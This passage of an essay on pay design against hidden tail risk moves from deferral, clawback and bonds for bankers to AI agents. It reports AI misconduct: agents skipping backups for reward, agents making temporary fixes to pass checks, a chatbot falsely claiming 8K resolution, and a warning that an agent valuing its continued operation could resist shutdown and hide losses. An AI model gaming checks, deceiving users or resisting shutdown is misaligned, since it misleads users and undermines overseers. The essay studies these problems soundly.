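where *w* is its wealth in dollars. Such an AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe.

This would deter tail selling only if the disaster cost the AI its own money. Suppose the AI expects $394 in future pay, can earn another $10 by skipping backups, and will lose everything if it destroys data. With the utility function above, it will skip backups if the chance of disaster is below about 0.19%, whereas a risk-neutral AI would skip them if the chance were below 2.5%. Risk aversion therefore deters the AI when disasters are moderately rare, but both AIs would accept a chance of one in 10,000.

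Risk aversion can make tail selling more attractive, because the seller's income is steady. Suppose honest work brings a $100 bonus 60% of the time, while a shortcut brings $60 in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and nothing otherwise. A risk-neutral AI would be almost indifferent between the two, but a risk-averse one would clearly prefer the shortcut. Forethought recognizes a similar danger: if developers made an AI too risk-averse, it might choose a near-certain $10 from stealing over a less certain $394 from cooperating.

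Training this kind of risk aversion seems feasible. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that the risk aversion carried over to unfamiliar situations in models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. It is still unclear whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough to secure an AI's cooperation.

But Forethought does not want the AI's caution to make it less useful at work. It suggests paying a risk-averse AI in a way that leads it to take the same risks with its employer's money as a risk-neutral one would, and compares this to hedge fund traders' bonuses. One of its proposed training methods sets the AI's payments so that maximizing expected utility is the same as maximizing expected reward. If the reward leaves out lost data, the AI has as much reason to skip backups as before.

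## Deferral and clawback for people: theory, rules and evidence

An objective that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can use only the outcomes seen so far. Another approach is to wait for more of them. An employer can defer pay until more of the consequences have appeared, or claw back pay already given if a loss appears later. Many banks also have malus clauses, which let them cancel deferred pay before the employee receives it. Foster and Young concluded that such measures do not separate skilled managers from mimics, but they may still discourage a manager of uncertain skill from selling tail risk.

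### Why tail risk is the best way to fake skill

*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) models a fund manager whose skill is uncertain at first. She and her investors learn about it from the fund's returns. Investors add money after good results until the fund is so large that they can expect no excess return after fees, so she collects the whole benefit of her skill. She can also secretly add fairly priced bets of any kind, which gain nothing on average but may improve her record.

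A simplified example shows which bet she should choose. Suppose investors estimate that she can earn an excess return of 2% on a very small fund, and that this return falls by one percentage point for every $100 million she manages. She does best with a $100 million fund, which earns 1% and lets her charge $1 million a year. If the estimate rose to 3%, she would run $150 million at 1.5% and charge $2.25 million. At 1% she could charge only $250,000, and at zero the fund would close. Suppose also that five extra points of return this year raise the estimate by one point, and that investors take the returns at face value.

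| Bet added this year | Chance of winning | Average fees next year |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1.00 million |
| Win 5% or lose 5% | 50% | $1.25 million |
| Win 5% or lose 45% | 90% | $2.03 million |
| Win 5% or lose 95% | 95% | $2.14 million |

Even the coin toss raises her expected fees, because a better reputation brings her both a higher return on each dollar and more dollars to manage. Bets with rare, large losses raise her expected fees much more. Once a loss is big enough to close the fund, making it bigger doesn't reduce her fees any further, and it lets her win more often.

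Makarov and Plantin find the same preference in a simplified version of their model, in which the manager cares about her current return and the reputation it brings. Although she can choose any pattern of gains and losses, she sells disaster insurance. She also adds random noise to the premiums so that investors cannot tell what she is doing.

A fund manager is more likely to gamble if skilled managers earn high returns for the risk they take, because each year's results then change investors' opinions more. The same is true if her skill works nearly as well on a large fund as on a small one, because a good reputation then brings in much more money. Impatience also makes gambling more likely, because a faked reputation does not last and an impatient manager cares less about losing it later. In Makarov and Plantin's model, with realistic values based on earlier work by Jonathan Berk and Richard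 Green, short-term contracts always led to some gambling.

The model also predicts that "fallen stars", managers who showed great promise and then had disappointing returns, are especially likely to gamble. *Optimal Contracts with Hidden Risk* (Li and Williams, 2022) describes a trader under similar pressure. In December 2007, Matthew Taylor of Goldman Sachs had lost most of his profits for the year and faced a much smaller bonus. He secretly bet $8.3 billion on S&P 500 futures and made false entries to hide the position, which cost the bank $118.4 million to unwind. Taylor admitted he wanted to improve his reputation and pay. His case is an example of hidden risk but not of selling tail risk, because a futures bet is about as likely to lose as to win.

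### Paying after the deception has worn off

A single gamble misleads investors only for a while, because later returns dilute its effect. In the example, a faked gain of 5% at first raises investors' estimate of the manager's skill by one percentage point. If they weight every year equally and treat their initial opinion as worth four years of data, the effect falls to half a point after six years of returns and to a quarter of a point after 16.

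Makarov and Plantin propose a long-term contract that relies on this. It delays the manager's pay so that what she receives depends on skill rather than on a lucky gamble. The payment dates depend on her cumulative performance, because her temptation to gamble changes with her record and a fixed delay would be hard to set well. The contract also adjusts the amount it owes her so that it is always worth at least what she could earn elsewhere and she has no reason to demand a new contract.

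This result is consistent with Foster and Young's, because the contract only has to stop the manager from gambling, not keep mimics out.

High-water marks are less reliable. Makarov and Plantin find that these marks do not encourage gambling if investors do not add or withdraw money in response to returns. If investors do, high-water marks generally fail to solve the problem.

Long delays in pay are also difficult if managers change jobs. In the model in *Seeking Alpha* (Acharya, Pagano and Volpin, 2011), firms whose managers cannot leave offer efficient long-term pay and learn how talented each manager is. When managers can leave, some move from firm to firm before anyone has fully learned how good they are. A new employer may also replace the deferred pay a recruit loses by leaving, which undoes the deferral unless the new employer can cancel the replacement too.

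### How much the manager must stand to lose

Pay for performance can encourage hidden risk. In Li and Williams's model, a manager can steal from the firm, and the owner cannot tell theft from bad luck. The owner therefore ties the manager's pay to the firm's results, so that stealing lowers it. But the manager can also raise the firm's income by secretly accepting a higher chance of a large loss. The owner mistakes the extra income for good management and rewards the manager for it.

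The manager will take the extra risk unless

*cost to him of a large loss* ≥ *his share of gains* × *size of the loss*

where the cost to him is a reduction in the value of his future pay. If the firm could lose $50 million and he gets 2 cents of every extra dollar it makes, the loss has to cost him at least $1 million. The probability of the loss does not appear because the risk is fairly priced. Doubling the probability doubles both his extra income and his expected punishment. Foster and Young's calculation for deposits led to the same rule, that a manager must bear at least as large a share of the loss as he receives of the gains.

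In one version of Li and Williams's model, the owner can achieve this with a constant salary and an account of deferred pay. The balance grows with the firm's assets, and the owner takes back part of it after a large loss. In their numerical example, discouraging the hidden risk nearly doubles what a large loss costs the manager, but reduces the sensitivity of his pay to ordinary results by less than 1%. The losses in this example are not rare, though. If the model's unit of time is a year, they occur about once a decade when the manager is careful and nearly every year when he is not.

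The owner may also decide that controlling risk is too expensive. In the same version, she lets the manager gamble if the firm has poor growth prospects or if she is much less risk-averse than he is. In another version, she lets him gamble if his stake in the firm is small, but if his stake is large, he avoids the risk without extra incentives. His stake tends to shrink over time, so firms drift toward high risk.

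DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi, in *Risking Other People's Money*, show how much a manager may need to have at stake. Suppose investors have to pay him $1 million more for a success than for an ordinary result, to stop him from slacking off or keeping some of the proceeds. He can secretly gamble, which raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points but adds a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would leave him with nothing. Before counting that possible loss, gambling gains him an average of $50,000. To deter him, investors would have to pay at least $50 million for an ordinary result, because gambling adds only a 0.1% chance of losing that pay. They might do better to let him gamble or to cancel the project.

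A bonus for surviving a disaster can be much cheaper. If a building survives an earthquake, its owner has evidence that the builder did not cut corners, and a financial crisis tests banks in a similar way. In the example, investors could promise the manager $50 million if the disaster strikes and the firm avoids the loss. They would pay it only one time in a thousand, so the average cost would be $50,000.

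DeMarzo and colleagues suggest paying this bonus with put options on other companies that would probably fail in the same disaster, on condition that the manager's own firm stays healthy. They acknowledge that this would also give him a reason to bring down competitors. For the method to work, investors must be able to see that the disaster has happened even when their own firm avoided the loss. DeMarzo and colleagues point out that a company with no oil spill may simply have been lucky. Investors must also know in advance which disasters to watch for, and a manager who is free to choose his bets can pick one they did not think of.

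When the relationship lasts for years, the manager's expected future pay rises and falls with his results, and he gambles after poor ones because he has little left to lose. In one numerical example, where the project is worth at most 100, the manager gambles whenever his expected future pay falls below 40, and investors do not start paying him in cash until it reaches 56. Investors do best to defer pay for longer when the manager can gamble.

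### Shrinking the operation after an accident

An employer can also reduce what a manager controls after a loss. Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2008), in *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, work out when this is necessary. A manager runs an operation of size *X*, which could be a factory, a hospital or a bank's loan book. Careful work lowers the rate of accidents but does not eliminate them. If she neglects precautions, she gains *B* per year for each unit of size, and the yearly accident rate rises by Δλ. She will take precautions only if each accident costs her at least

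*bX*, where *b* = *B*/Δλ

in expected future pay. But she has limited liability, so she cannot lose more than the pay she expects.

Suppose neglecting precautions is worth $1,000 a year to the manager for every $1 million of operations, and raises the accident rate by 2 percentage points. Then *b* is $50,000 per $1 million. If she runs $100 million, each accident must reduce her expected future pay by $5 million. If she expected $8 million before an accident, she has $3 million left after it. That is enough to keep her careful with only $60 million of operations, so the principal has to cut the operation by 40%. If another accident followed immediately, she would have no future pay left to lose, so the principal would have to close the operation.

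Biais and colleagues find that the best contract shrinks the operation only when necessary. Shrinking is generally necessary after an accident if the manager's expected pay beforehand was less than 2*bX*. If there are no accidents, the manager's expected pay grows until the principal starts paying her in cash, and the principal may let the operation expand. In the long run, the operation shrinks to nothing if its maximum growth rate is low, but can keep growing if that rate is high.

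Biais and colleagues mention position limits for bank traders as a possible use. Their contract suits serious accidents that leave something to manage afterward, but it works less well for very rare disasters. If neglecting precautions raised the accident rate by only 0.01 percentage points, *b* would be $10 million per $1 million of operations. Few managers expect to earn ten times the value of what they manage, so hardly any operation would be small enough for the contract to keep them careful.

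### When compulsory deferral backfires

Deferral has a drawback because employees would rather be paid sooner. In *Only Time Will Tell* (2021), Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp treat the best time to pay as a compromise between this impatience and the information that arrives during the wait. In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), they study what happens if a regulator makes banks defer pay for longer than the banks would choose.

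The shareholders in this model expect the government to rescue the bank's creditors, which lets the bank borrow cheaply for risky projects. They therefore pay the manager to take less care than would be best for society, and she does so without deceiving them. Her choices affect the bank's chance of failure for years afterward, so their best contract pays her a bonus if the bank is still in business on a certain date.

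Paying the bonus later might not make her more careful, even if nothing else in the contract changed. The bonus would depend on the bank surviving for longer, which is a reason to take care. But it would also be worth less to her, because she has to wait and the bank might fail through no fault of hers. In practice, the shareholders can also adjust her salary or the size of the bonus to get whatever level of care they want. The rule works only if it makes care cheaper for them relative to carelessness.

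A moderate minimum delay reliably makes the manager more careful if she has good job offers elsewhere. Those offers determine how much her pay must be worth, so the shareholders can make her more careful only by paying her later. Contracts for greater care would therefore already have a late bonus, and a slightly longer minimum delay raises the cost only of contracts for less care. If her outside options are poor, the shareholders might instead have obtained greater care with a bigger bonus, and the rule could then make her more or less careful.

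In the model, a sufficiently strict deferral rule always leads shareholders to choose less care, because greater care requires a bigger bonus and a bigger bonus costs more to defer. Suppose the manager discounts future pay by 5% a year more than the shareholders do. Deferring a bonus for seven years then adds about 41% to its cost, which is $410,000 for a $1 million bonus that motivates a little care, but $1.2 million for a $3 million bonus that motivates a lot. Waiting also gives the shareholders more information, which could offset some of this cost, but not enough to prevent the reduction in care if the delay is long enough.

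A rule requiring clawback of bonuses adds nothing in this model, because shareholders who must defer a bonus will already make it depend on the bank's survival until the payment date. If the manager has good outside offers, shareholders will also turn part of the bonus into salary. Clawback helps only if it also covers salary and the manager's outside offers are good enough.

Hoffmann and colleagues would rather have regulators require shareholders to fund more of the bank with their own money, so that shareholders have a reason to care about losses. Their argument is strongest when shareholders want the risk. If a manager is hiding the risk from shareholders, they already have a reason to defer her pay, and a regulator is unlikely to know the right delay better than they do.

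### The rules in 2026

The main US clawback rule for listed companies is Rule 10D-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022 under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Under it, stock exchanges must require the companies they list to have a clawback policy. When a company restates its accounts to correct a material error, it must work out what its executives' bonuses would have been on the corrected figures and recover any excess they received over the previous three financial years. This applies even if the executives were not at fault.

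Selling tail risk does not by itself trigger this rule. If a company sells crash insurance and accounts for it correctly, its past profits were real and it has nothing to restate after the crash. Its executives can keep their bonuses from the good years unless the company misstated the value of its positions or has a broader clawback policy.

European rules deal more directly with risk. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, banks must defer at least 40% of the variable pay of staff whose work materially affects the bank's risk, and at least 60% if the amount is particularly high. The minimum deferral period is generally four years, or five for the senior management of significant banks. The directive also requires malus or clawback arrangements.

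The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU, with longer delays for some senior managers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly relaxed the rules in October 2025, and the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) sets out the changes.

| | Earlier UK rules | Rules since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum deferral for higher-paid senior managers | 7 years | 4 years |
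| Minimum deferral for other covered staff | 4 or 5 years | 4 years |
| When those senior managers can start to receive deferred pay | Year 3 | Year 1 |
| Minimum deferred from a £1 million bonus | £600,000 | £468,000 |

The last figure fell because banks must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, instead of 60% of the whole bonus. In their announcement, the regulators describe the change for senior managers as a cut from eight years to four, because they also abolished a rule that stopped managers from selling deferred shares for up to a year after receiving them. The new rules became mandatory on January 1, 2026 for banks whose performance year is the calendar year, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, though banks could adopt many of them earlier.

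The regulators wanted to bring the UK closer to other countries' rules and make it easier for banks to attract staff. They also hoped that banks would pay less in fixed salaries and more in bonuses, which a bank can cut if something goes wrong. On safety, the PRA cited its own analysis, which found that in recent years 70% of bad outcomes came to light within four years of the decisions that caused them, but less than half did within three. Banks may defer pay for longer than the rules require, and the regulators expect them to freeze deferred pay during an investigation.

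These figures support four years over three, but the amount still unpaid shrinks well before the fourth year. Suppose a manager receives the deferred £468,000 in four equal yearly payments. After three years, only £117,000 of the original £1 million is still unpaid, and more than half of the bad outcomes have yet to appear. The bank can cancel that £117,000, but it must use clawback to recover money it has already paid. Hoffmann and colleagues report a UK clawback period of seven to ten years for cases of severe underperformance.

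The PRA's analysis also provides little evidence about tail risk, because it can count only problems that someone has already discovered. Suppose a manager's strategy has a 5% chance of disaster each year. The chance of avoiding disaster is 81% over a four-year deferral period and 70% over the old seven-year period. Even under the stricter old rule, a manager taking this kind of risk would usually have collected the whole bonus.

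### Have the rules reduced tail risk?

The effects on pay are easier to see than the effects on risk. The regulators' announcement (PRA, 2025) describes a trend among banks toward fixed pay. This fits the prediction that shareholders will adjust the parts of a contract that the rules don't restrict, but it may have other causes, such as the cap on bankers' bonuses that the UK removed in 2023. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Colonnello and coauthors as evidence that banks change fixed pay and the size of bonuses in response to regulation.

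The US rule takes back bonuses that executives earned on wrong figures, which gives them less reason to inflate profits. It may also give them a reason to resist admitting an error, because a restatement triggers the clawback. A fall in restatements could therefore mean that accounts have become more accurate or that companies have become slower to correct them. Neither change would show that companies were taking less tail risk.

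Some evidence suggests that tail selling was a problem before most of these rules existed. Makarov and Plantin cite a 2012 finding by Jiang and Kelly that a significant number of hedge funds were exposed to tail risk. They also cite the Swiss bank UBS, which told shareholders in 2008 that its pay system had not effectively distinguished profits due to skill from profits due to cheap funding. But this evidence cannot show whether deferral or clawback would have changed what the funds or the bank did.

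Counting bank failures is a poor way to test whether deferral reduces tail risk, because failures are rare. Suppose we compare 200 banks that have a deferral rule with 200 similar banks that don't, and the rule cuts each bank's chance of failing in a year from 1% to 0.5%. After ten years, we would expect about ten failures in the first group and 20 in the second. Even if failures were independent, that difference would be only about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Bank failures also tend to cluster in crises, so ten years of data might provide only one test of the rule.

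Researchers can get results sooner by measuring how much a bank's profits or share price fluctuate, but such measures can make a seller of tail risk look safer than it is, as the Sharpe ratio does.

The UK's shorter deferral periods do not provide a clean experiment either. The minimum changed for all affected banks at about the same time, and each bank can keep a longer period. Banks that do so may be more cautious, in which case they would probably have fewer disasters whether or not deferral works.

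## Deferral and clawback for learning agents

Deferral and clawback influence bankers because bankers think about their future pay. A policy in training does not anticipate future rewards, but a developer can still delay scoring an episode or correct the score later. After deployment, an operator can similarly withhold or take away an agent's computing budget, its permissions, or money that someone has posted as a guarantee.

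### Scoring late and correcting a score

Suppose the database agent skips a backup, and its change corrupts a table that nobody opens for a month. Under deferral, the developer stores the episode and trains on it a month later, with a reward of 1 − 20,000 = −19,999. Under clawback, the developer trains on the reward of 1 immediately, then trains on the stored episode again a month later with a reward of −20,000. The developer does not have to raise the reward to make up for the delay, as a bank would for a banker's deferred bonus, because a policy has no preference for earlier rewards.

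Deferral and clawback give the same total reward, but they may affect the policy differently. Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds that the agent skips a backup, and let π be the resulting probability. An update on an episode with a skipped backup moves this parameter in proportion to the reward times (1 − π). If the agent skipped 20% of backups when it ran the episode and skips 99% by the time the loss appears, 1 − π has fallen from 0.8 to 0.01. Training algorithms commonly correct for such changes by multiplying the update by the new probability divided by the old one, which is 4.95 here. Even with this correction, the clawback has about a sixteenth of the effect the same penalty would have had at the start. Deferral avoids this only if the developer also stops training on other episodes during the wait.

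Under GRPO, the developer would also have to keep the other attempts at the same task, because changing one attempt's reward changes the group's average and therefore the advantage of every attempt.

### Latent faults and expired gambles

Waiting helps only if there is still a fault to find. A latent fault is damage or a weakness that already exists and may come to light later, such as a corrupted table or insecure code that an attacker has not yet noticed. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of how well agents repair failing computer systems, gives another example. Some agents deliberately made a temporary recovery instead of a durable fix to pass the checks. The system works when the evaluator looks at it and fails again later.

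If 5% of the remaining faults appear each month, the share that has appeared after *n* months is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 46% after a year and 84% after three years.

Waiting does not expose a gamble that has already ended harmlessly. If the agent skips a backup and the change goes well, nobody ever needs the missing copy, and the episode will look as successful in three years as it does today. The same is true of Oz's calls once they have expired worthless. Suppose the agent does 1,000 jobs a month without backups, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of immediate disaster. If the first month passes safely, waiting another year will reveal nothing more about those jobs. The next 12,000 jobs have a 70% chance of including a disaster, but a developer who scored each job on the day it was done would see that disaster just as soon.

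| Months of waiting | Latent faults found, if all appear at 5% a month | Latent faults found, if half appear at 10% a month and half at 0.5% | Expired gambles found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | None |
| 12 | 46% | 39% | None |
| 36 | 84% | 57% | None |

The third column is probably more realistic. Obvious faults appear early, and the ones that remain are harder to find. A long wait therefore achieves less than the first few months suggest.

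Some shortcuts combine both kinds of risk. An agent that turns off a company's nightly backups leaves behind a wrong setting, which somebody may notice, and also creates a new risk of losing data every night. Deferring the reward allows time for the setting to be noticed or for any disaster it causes to occur. Deferral is therefore a reasonable remedy for insecure code, but a poor one for skipping a backup before a single change.

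### What the delay costs

If every update had to wait a month for its scores, a training run of 1,000 updates would take 83 years. In practice, a developer would keep training in the meantime and correct the scores as losses appeared. By the time a loss appears, the developer may have replaced the model, and a negative update to a retired model achieves nothing. The developer can still add the episode, with its true outcome, to the next model's training data.

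Scoring an agent only on what is visible each day gives faster feedback, but can reward behavior that does harm later. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built a simulated produce wholesaler in which an agent does the buying for 90 days. If the wholesaler doesn't fill a restaurant's whole order, the restaurant may order less for weeks. When they trained an agent on daily measures of how well it restocked individual products, those scores rose but profit over the 90 days fell.

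They then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the later consequences of its actions. They restored the simulator to a saved morning between days 60 and 85 and had the model continue from there to the end four times. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it made more profit than the archived run from the same morning, and 0 otherwise. Waiting 30 simulated days for a result takes only computing time.

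On a business it had not seen in training, the trained model bought emergency stock more consistently to protect its customers' orders. It withdrew that protection an average of 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 before training. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in 12 to one in 12. Average profit improved by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the improvement could easily be chance.

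Bansal and colleagues also tried rewarding the model in dollars, which in principle preserves the size of a loss, but this worked worse. An attempt that crashed because of a formatting error or an overlong output counted as a loss of $65,000. Every attempt that avoided crashing looked excellent by comparison, even one that made $3,000 less than the archived run. The share of attempts that finished fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% under the pass-fail reward. A developer who wants the reward to include large late losses therefore still has to keep them from hiding the differences between other outcomes.

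### Which action caused the loss?

A late loss may follow hundreds of actions, most of them harmless. The simplest approach is to lower the probability of every action in the episode, but *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) describes how this can teach a model not to correct its mistakes, because the correcting steps are penalized too. Similarly, if the database agent noticed the damage and reported it, a clawback on the whole episode would discourage reporting.

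Several recent methods assign blame more precisely. In *My FAULT* (2026), a language model judge reads a failed attempt and picks the decisive step. In one illustrative example, an agent kept searching the same places for a lettuce, and the method put about 82% of the penalty on the step the judge had picked. *RELACE* (2026) describes a method that needs no judge. After the episode ends, the method compares the model's original probability of taking each action with the probability if the model had known the outcome.

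*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) takes the most direct approach, returning to one decision, trying a different action, and running the task to the end again. In one case, an agent had fixed a bug with a small edit. The replay tried a sweeping rewrite instead, which passed the test for that bug but broke a different feature, so the small edit earned credit. The method requires the developer to restore the environment to its state at the time of the decision, which is easy for a code repository but not for a company's live database. A single replay would also almost always miss a rare harm, such as a disaster that follows a skipped backup once in 10,000 runs.

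When the only feedback is a total for a long period, a developer can estimate a reward for each kind of action so that the estimates add up to the total. Gao, Meng and Blanchet (2026) tested this method in *Seeking Disagreement*. On a simple advertising problem, it learned much better than a standard algorithm that used the delayed totals directly. Its results in a harder maze task were noisier. The method compares periods with different mixes of actions, so if the agent skipped the backup in every job, the estimates could not separate the effect of skipping from the effect of doing the job.

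All these methods start from a loss that someone has observed, so they cannot help with a gamble that paid off.

### Simulating the consequences

A developer can avoid the wait by showing evaluators a simulated future. *RLHS* describes this method for a shopping chatbot. A simulated customer asks for advice and decides what to buy, then a language model simulates the outcome to show whether the product met the customer's needs. The evaluator rates the conversation after seeing this outcome. When evaluators instead gave ordinary feedback at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while customers' actual results got worse. For example, the chatbot learned to claim falsely that a television had 8K resolution.

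The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of a chatbot trained by one of these methods.

| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is a large improvement, and the ratings made before the outcome barely show it. But a television without 8K resolution is a common disappointment that the simulator could easily reveal.

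The argument for the method is that it works even if the simulator is inaccurate. The simulator is not given what the chatbot said, so the chatbot cannot raise its rating by making the simulated future look better. This protects against an agent that misleads its evaluator, but not against a simulator that leaves out the disaster. An agent that skips backups would score well in such a simulator without misleading anybody.

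Making simulators more accurate is also difficult. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a language model that accurately predicted the possible results of a robot's push until researchers trained it further on pairwise comparisons from a truthful judge. This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that could not happen, and the robot then avoided safe pushes. Training on actual outcomes moved at most 1.4 points, but developers lack such data for rare disasters. A simulator can also go out of date. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports that a fixed model for predicting rewards became less reliable as the system it was scoring changed.

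Another way to avoid the wait is to train on events whose outcomes are already known. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 5,120 questions about news events, giving it only articles published before each event. If the model gave the event a probability *p*, its reward was ln *p* if the event happened and ln(1 − *p*) if it did not. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's average squared error fell by 27%, and it beat a model seven times its size.

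This works because a forecast does not change the event, so we can use one stored outcome to score any forecast, whereas we can use the record of a database job to score only what the agent did. Turtel and colleagues also kept every probability between 0.1% and 99.9% for numerical stability, which capped the model's loss at 6.9 points per question. This kind of cap hides tail risk, because a model trained this way cannot distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from a risk of one in 10,000.

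As with clipped rewards, simulation is more useful for hidden tail risk if the developer deliberately causes a known disaster. After every job, test code could destroy the data in a copy of the system and check whether the agent had left a way to restore it. A missing backup would count as a failure every time, even if going without one had done no harm.

### Paying a deployed model

Most models' weights stay fixed after deployment. Rewards can affect an agent with fixed weights only through what it reads about their terms or through the resources and permissions it has.

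Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes rewarding personal AI assistants with computing credits that they can use on later tasks. Each assistant has a basic computing budget and can earn bonuses, which stay in escrow until someone has verified the result. It also receives a tenure reserve if it remains in service for a minimum number of reviews.

Su tested the full system only in a simulation of 3,000-task workloads. Compared with an assistant on a fixed setup, the system raised the value of completed work per unit of cost from 7.09 to 16.67 and reduced the share of success claims that were false from 33% to 12%. But the simulated agent is a formula that sets effort to maximize pay, so it responds to incentives by assumption. Even then, removing the tenure element changed the value per unit of cost by only 0.1%. According to Su, the bonuses alone made effort worthwhile in this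 simulation.

The simulated system claws back bonuses when an audit detects false claims about finished work. An agent can take hidden tail risk without making such claims. With a review every 100 tasks, as in the simulation, an agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per task would have a 90% chance of passing ten reviews and collecting its reserve.

Su also ran a separate experiment on language models, with 60 tasks under each of four conditions (240 runs). Some prompts included a message that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on success. With the same model and budget, the success rate was 87% with this message and 90% without it, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.62). The model always succeeded at three of the four kinds of task, so only the 15 scheduling tasks could show an effect.

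Su found that changing the resources did raise success, to 100%. The change was to send the more valuable tasks to a more expensive model and allow a second attempt after a failure. The result therefore shows that more capable systems do better, not that a model works harder to earn resources. Su writes that "we cannot pay a language model". The experiment did not test the escrow or the reserve.

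Larger experiments also suggest that promises have little effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested seven models by having them choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or saving the lives of different groups. The choices were consistent enough to predict new ones 94% of the time. The models then wrote essays, reports and translations for a competition in which winning would bring about an outcome they had ranked either high or low. Judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time.

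Threats may work no better. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told a small model, Mistral 7B, that it could lose money. The motivation it reported before the task rose from 81 to 89, but its performance score did not change significantly (5.11 to 5.06). Threatening it with punishment made its performance slightly worse.

These experiments measured the quality of ordinary work, so a threat could still affect a choice such as whether to make a backup. The o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues studied did respond to what they had learned about a grader, although they had learned it through further training. A developer might likewise train a model to avoid losing a deposit. That training would need episodes in which the model lost its deposit, and the disasters that trigger such losses would be as scarce as in any other training.

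Even real losses often fail to change what an agent does. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 quarters in the wholesale simulator in which failed deliveries drove customers away. The agents kept notes from day to day, but they wrote that their own failures had caused the fall in orders in only 21.4% of these quarters. In 3.7% of the quarters, the agent also extended protection to all its customers within three days. One model, Grok 4.7, identified the cause in 26 quarters but never extended protection to all its customers that quickly.

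A company that wants backups would therefore do better to tell the agent to make them than to threaten it with a fine. It could also remove the agent's permission to change data without a backup, which works whatever the agent wants. An agent that did care about its reserve might resist shutdown. Su warns that making continued operation valuable to an agent gives it a reason to do so. The agent would have the same reason to hide a loss.

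### Who loses a forfeited bond

An agent has no money except what somebody gives it. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing time and forfeit it if they break their contracts. But whoever bought the computing time bears that loss, and users may bear some of it too, because their later tasks have fewer resources.

Most recent proposals therefore collect from a company. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), the agent's fee stays in escrow until its work passes an evaluation, and the service provider posts collateral for tasks that involve moving a client's money. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a system that pays verified claims from the provider's reserve. *The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends relying at first on the liability of an agent's sponsor. These arrangements influence the agent only through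 what the company decides to do, but they can reduce tail risk because the company can retrain the model, restrict its permissions or insist on backups.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) state in *Resourced Authority* that the agent owns nothing. In their proposal, the people an agent affects pay to support or oppose letting it run for another period. The company that operates the agent puts a bond in escrow and forfeits it if the agent causes verified harm. As long as the agent stays within its authorized limits, the company cannot lose more than the bond.

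The cap brings back limited liability. Suppose a precaution costs the deployer $50,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $100 million disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth taking. But with a $20 million bond, the precaution saves the deployer only $20,000 a year in expected forfeits. A risk-neutral deployer would have a reason to pay for it only if the bond exceeded $50 million.

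Compensation also goes only to harmed people who had paid to oppose the agent. People who did not know about a risk would have had no reason to oppose it, so victims of hidden tail risk might receive nothing. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from their design's intended uses, and say its liability rules are unsuitable where harm is delayed, diffuse or contested.

Other designs depend on defining the loss beforehand. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) proposes setting the bond, the type of loss it covers and the payout before the agent acts. Claims that need judgment go to arbitration or are not covered. This could work for a deleted database, where the loss is easy to verify, but not for a disaster that nobody listed in advance.

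A company can also avoid a clawback by abandoning the agent's identity. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models online markets in which an agent's good record brings it more business, but its owner can cheaply start again under a new name. The owner behaves honestly only if the record is worth more than the owner could gain by cheating once and starting over. A seller of tail risk can build up a good record until the disaster happens and then return with a new identity, without having to choose a moment to cheat.

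Gatta and colleagues find that a posted stake can discourage cheating but also makes honest work more expensive. The longer the stake must stay in place, the more it costs. If a company could earn 5% a year more by using the money elsewhere, holding a $1 million bond costs it $50,000 for one year and about $158,000 for three. If faults appear at 5% a month, the bond covers 46% of them over one year and 84% over three. For a gamble that has already expired, the extra two years cost $108,000 and add no coverage.

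## Track-record tests and authority that grows with results

A principal who cannot penalize an agent for a disaster can still limit how large a disaster the agent could cause until it has earned more trust. This requires a test of the agent's record that the agent cannot pass by tail selling, and a rule for how much to entrust to it in the meantime.

### Growing twentyfold

Foster and Young (2012), in *A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns*, proposed a test that assumes only that an unskilled manager cannot expect to beat the benchmark in any period, whatever happened before. Let *C* be the value of a dollar invested in the fund divided by the value of a dollar invested in the benchmark at the same time. Without skill, the expected value of *C* next year equals its value now. This makes *C* a martingale, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. *C* also cannot fall below zero.

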